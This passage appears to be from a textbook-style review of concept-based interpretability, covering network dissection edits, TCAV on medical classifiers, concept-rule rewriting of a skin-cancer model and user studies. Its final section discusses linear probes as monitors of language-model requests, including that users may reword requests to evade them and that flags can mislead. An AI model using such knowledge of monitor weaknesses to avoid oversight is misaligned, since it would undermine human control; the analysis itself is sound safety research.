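| Edit | Answer before | Predicted answer | Answers of the four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn the water blue | swimming hole | anything else | grotto (3), hot spring |
| paste an igloo into a corridor | corridor | clean room | clean room, alcove, igloo, corridor |
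| paste a cradle into a street | street | fire escape | fire escape (2), cradle, street |
| paste washing machines onto a forest path | forest path | viaduct | viaduct (3), laundromat |

The cradle edit relies on the unit for vertical rails, whose label was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". ResNet-18 gave the predicted answer every time, and the other networks did so in 6 of 12 cases. Mu and Andreas chose the examples to illustrate the method, so these aren't general success rates. They also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. Very small objects had no effect. Above that size, the igloo worked quite reliably and the cradle less so, while the washing machines sometimes produced "aqueduct" instead of "viaduct".

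Mu and Andreas did the same with the network that decides whether one sentence follows from another. One unit responds to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and supports the answer "contradiction". In one pair, the first sentence says that three women are preparing a meal, and the second says that the ladies are cooking. They changed the second to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which may or may not be true given the first, and the network answered "contradiction". Another unit responds to "sitting" when the word appears only in the second sentence. In a pair about a woman reaching into a golf hole, they deleted the part about reaching, so she could well be sitting. The network still answered "contradiction", as expected from the unit's label.

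A correct prediction of this kind is better evidence than a high IoU. The search picks a label because it fits the available pictures, so the choice depends on whatever correlations those pictures contain. Few of them show an igloo in a corridor, so the edit tests the label on a combination that didn't help to select it. The prediction is also about the network's output, which IoU doesn't measure. And it could easily be wrong, since a classifier with 365 scene classes could misclassify a corridor as any of 363 classes other than the predicted one.

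However, the edits don't show that they work through the labelled unit. All four networks changed their answer when the water turned blue, and three of them don't contain the unit that suggested the edit. As Mu and Andreas point out, this consistency suggests a bias in the training data. For text, someone could have predicted some of the results without looking inside the network, because "sleeping" and "nobody" are the two words most strongly associated with contradictions in the dataset. To test the unit, one could ablate it and check whether the edit still changes the network's answer.

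The same experiments suggest that good labels are sometimes most useful as warnings. For each unit, Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate it. This accuracy tended to be higher for units with a higher IoU in the scene classifier (a correlation of 0.31), but lower for such units in the sentence network (−0.60). Deciding whether one sentence follows from another takes more than spotting a word, so a unit that a short formula describes well probably reflects a shortcut.

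### Diabetic eye disease

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4, and doctors assign them by looking for signs such as tiny aneurysms or scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one.

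A type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also had a fairly high score for grade 1. This fits the network's frequent mistake of classifying grade 1 as grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less importance for grade 1.

This diagnosis of the error is plausible, and it came from a real medical network rather than a toy example. But it is one doctor's reading of one score, and a TCAV score can be high because of something that accompanies the sign. The obvious test is to do what she asked for and see whether the network improves.

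### Telling a skin-cancer classifier what to ignore

*Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for giving a network this kind of instruction. Its networks classify close-up photographs of skin as melanoma or benign. Such photographs contain many confounds, including rulers, hairs, air pockets, and the dark corners that some cameras produce. According to an earlier study it cites, networks reached an AUC of 0.73 even when the lesion was completely covered.

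Their method has four steps:

1. Make heatmaps of the areas that influence the network's answers, and group similar ones automatically. A person looks at each group and names the confound, if there is one.
2. Train a CAV for each confound and for 12 signs that dermatologists use, with 70 positive and 70 negative pictures each.
3. Replace the network's last layer with a new one that sees only how strongly each CAV is present in the picture.
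4. Let a person state a rule such as "ignore dark corners", and train the new layer with an extra penalty for breaking it.

If $s$ is the score for dark corners and $\hat y$ is the output, the penalty is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial s}\right)^2$$

added up over the training pictures. It is zero when small changes in the dark-corner score don't affect the output.

To test this, they assembled five sets of photographs in which every training picture of one class had a particular confound. The test pictures didn't follow that pattern. These are the accuracies over both classes:

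| Confound, and the class that had it | Ordinary network | Concept scores, no rule | Concept scores and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| dark corners, melanoma | 60.9% | 59.4% | 83.2% |
| hairs, benign | 64.3% | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| dark borders, benign | 72.1% | 73.4% | 75.9% |
| rulers, benign | 77.9% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| air pockets, melanoma | 60.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |

Once the dark corners were gone, the ordinary network recognised only 23% of melanomas and called most of them benign. The rule raised the share recognised to 85%. The gains for rulers and air pockets were small, and the one for rulers was well within the variation between training runs.

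In the middle column, translating the network's activations into named concepts didn't make it more accurate, because it still relied on the confound, which now had a name. The improvement came from a person acting on that name. The new layer's logical form wasn't essential, since an ordinary small network in its place reached 83.1% on the dark-corner pictures with the same penalty.

This is good evidence that the CAV for dark corners captured what was misleading the classifier, because we wouldn't expect suppressing a direction unrelated to the confound to help so much. But the test was favourable, since each set had one strong confound and Yan and colleagues knew which one it was. They also tried to reduce the effect of skin tone in a separate network, but this helped much less, raising the AUC on dark skin from 0.58 to 0.60.

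### A second look at the medical concepts

Yan and colleagues also concluded that the corrected network bases its diagnoses on meaningful clinical signs. Nicolson and colleagues used this application to show how such a conclusion can go wrong. They trained their own melanoma classifier on a similar collection of photographs, because the originals weren't publicly available, and added TCAV scores, which Yan and colleagues hadn't used. Their results therefore test the reasoning but don't replicate the original study.

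In the first results, irregular versions of the clinical signs had high TCAV scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers. Scores for the confounds were often not significant. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the network works much like a human expert.

But the clinical CAVs weren't accurate enough to support this. When Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs against random pictures, the CAVs were right only 50% to 65% of the time. Using pictures without the sign as negatives raised this to 60% to 75%, but it also made the CAVs for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, often more similar to each other than to any others.

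Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happens because opposite signs share the same negative pictures. A small example shows how. Suppose unit 1 is 2 whenever a lesion has visible blood vessels, and unit 2 is 1 if they are regular and −1 if they are irregular. Both units are 0 if there are no vessels. Using differences of means, we get:

| Positive pictures | Negative pictures | Direction |
|---|---|---|
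| regular vessels | no vessels | (2, 1) |
| irregular vessels | no vessels | (2, −1) |
| regular vessels | irregular vessels | (0, 2) |

The first two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, because both mostly represent the presence of vessels. If the melanoma score depends only on unit 1, a TCAV analysis will show that regular and irregular vessels both favour melanoma, although the score doesn't depend on whether the vessels are regular. The third direction represents only the difference between regular and irregular vessels. In the real network the similarity was just 0.11, but Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that they couldn't interpret the clinical scores. Agreement between layers doesn't show that a direction is named correctly, because a wrongly named direction can give the same result in every layer.

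The CAVs for the confounds were much more accurate, at 80% to 90%, but their TCAV scores were less consistent. Rulers seemed to count towards melanoma in one layer and against it in a later one, even though the CAVs in the two layers were almost equally accurate. There was weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners.

This casts doubt on the claim about what the network relied on after Yan and colleagues removed the confound, but not on the rise from 23% to 85%, which they measured on new pictures. Removing a named confound requires only one good direction and a test set without the confound, but to show that a network reasons like a dermatologist, researchers need every clinical direction to represent the concept it is named after.

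### How many concepts can people use?

A correct explanation can still be too complicated to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online. Participants looked at a photograph, marked which concepts on a list were present, and saw how their choices changed the scores of four possible scenes. They then guessed which scene the network had predicted. One group saw example pictures of each scene instead of concepts.

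| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the participant's choices gave the highest score to the scene the network had picked. Guessing would give 25%. The study used only photographs for which the correct list of concepts leads to the network's answer, so someone who recognised every concept correctly would have scored 100%. Participants fell more than a third short of that, entirely because of how they judged the concepts. This is a practical version of scoring a rule with its names in place, and it shows that a rule that fits perfectly can be much less accurate when people apply it.

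The lead over example pictures is too small to mean much. If the four groups were about the same size, the difference of 4.8 points between the first and last rows has a standard error of about 7. Asked which explanation they preferred, 82% of participants chose one with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose one with 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts.

### Do the explanations improve decisions?

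Predicting a network's answer is useful to researchers, but most users want to know whether the answer is right. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* with 705 people and two tasks: recognising fraudulent emails and distinguishing two sparrow species. Their concept bottleneck models computed the answer from six predicates, such as "time pressure" for emails.

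Each person classified ten items. The model was right about eight of them and wrong about two, but participants didn't know which. These are the results for the emails:

| What people saw | Accuracy on all emails | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| no help | 76% | – |
| the model's answer | 81% | 55% |
| the answer and the predicates | 83% | 68% |
| the same, with predicates they could change | 83% | – |

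Anyone who always followed the model would have been right 80% of the time. Seeing the model's answer helped people, but the further gain from seeing the predicates wasn't statistically significant over all emails. On the fifth of emails that the model got wrong, the gain was 13 points and just significant, which accounts for the whole difference between 81% and 83%. The predicates seem to have helped people notice when not to trust the model.

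People who could change the predicates mostly changed those the model had detected incorrectly. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both tasks that such models, and especially the ability to change predicates, can improve accuracy, but only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the predicates, and actively use the interaction. They also found signs that incorrectly detected predicates reduce people's trust in the model.

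Experts may benefit too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 photographs of skin lesions, first with only an AI system's answer and later with explanations as well. The explanations named the signs of melanoma or of a harmless mole and marked where they were. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or about half an extra correct diagnosis per person. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

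The gain was statistically significant, but everyone saw the same photographs twice, with the conditions in the same order, so part of it may come from the second look. The gain also doesn't show that the explanations describe how the network reached its answer. Pointing out an irregular border could help a dermatologist even if the network had ignored it.

Other medical studies are smaller and often measure opinions instead of decisions. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found six studies of concept-based explanations, with promising results. In the largest, 46 participants judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. In two studies of prostate scans, seven radiologists scored the scans more accurately when they used interactive concept explanations, while heatmap-style explanations didn't help ten radiologists find lesions.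 These two studies had too few people and differed too much in design to show which type of explanation is better.

### When a match is enough

Some applications don't need an explanation. For example, a linear probe can monitor a language model for requests about weapons. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only one multiplication per unit. The probe only has to flag the right requests, whether or not the model itself uses the direction that the probe reads.

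Kim and colleagues suggested using TCAV scores to detect manipulated pictures. They altered a picture imperceptibly so that a network classified it as a zebra with 99% confidence, and did the same with what was essentially random noise. In both cases, the pattern of TCAV scores differed from that of real zebras. A detector could flag pictures whose scores depart from the usual pattern, even if nobody knew why they differed. Kim and colleagues caution, however, that this may not be enough for a real defence.

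A detector does need a match that holds on the data it will be used on. The sky feature from the earlier example detects snow well only as long as snow and blue sky appear together. The melanoma classifier failed in the same way when the dark corners disappeared. The problem is harder for a language model monitor, because users may reword their requests to avoid detection. Accuracy on held-out examples from the probe's own dataset doesn't measure whether the match holds outside that dataset.

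When a probe looks for rare events, most of its alarms can be false even if the data doesn't shift. Suppose a probe catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 requests, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so about 91% of its alarms will be false. It may still be useful for choosing which requests to examine more closely, but not for blocking users automatically.

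A detector's success is misleading when someone uses it to explain why the model acted. Suppose the probe flags a request as dangerous and the model refuses to answer. The flag doesn't show that the model refused because it recognised the danger. The refusal may have depended on a single word, while the probe read the general topic from a direction that played no part in the refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe was almost perfect as a detector, but removing its direction left most of the model's answers unchanged.

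To support the stronger claim about refusals, someone would have to intervene on the direction and check whether the model still refuses. They would also have to vary the request to see whether the danger or the wording makes the difference. This second test is worth running even for a plain detector, because it shows where the detector will fail, as it did for Ma and colleagues' "reasoning features".
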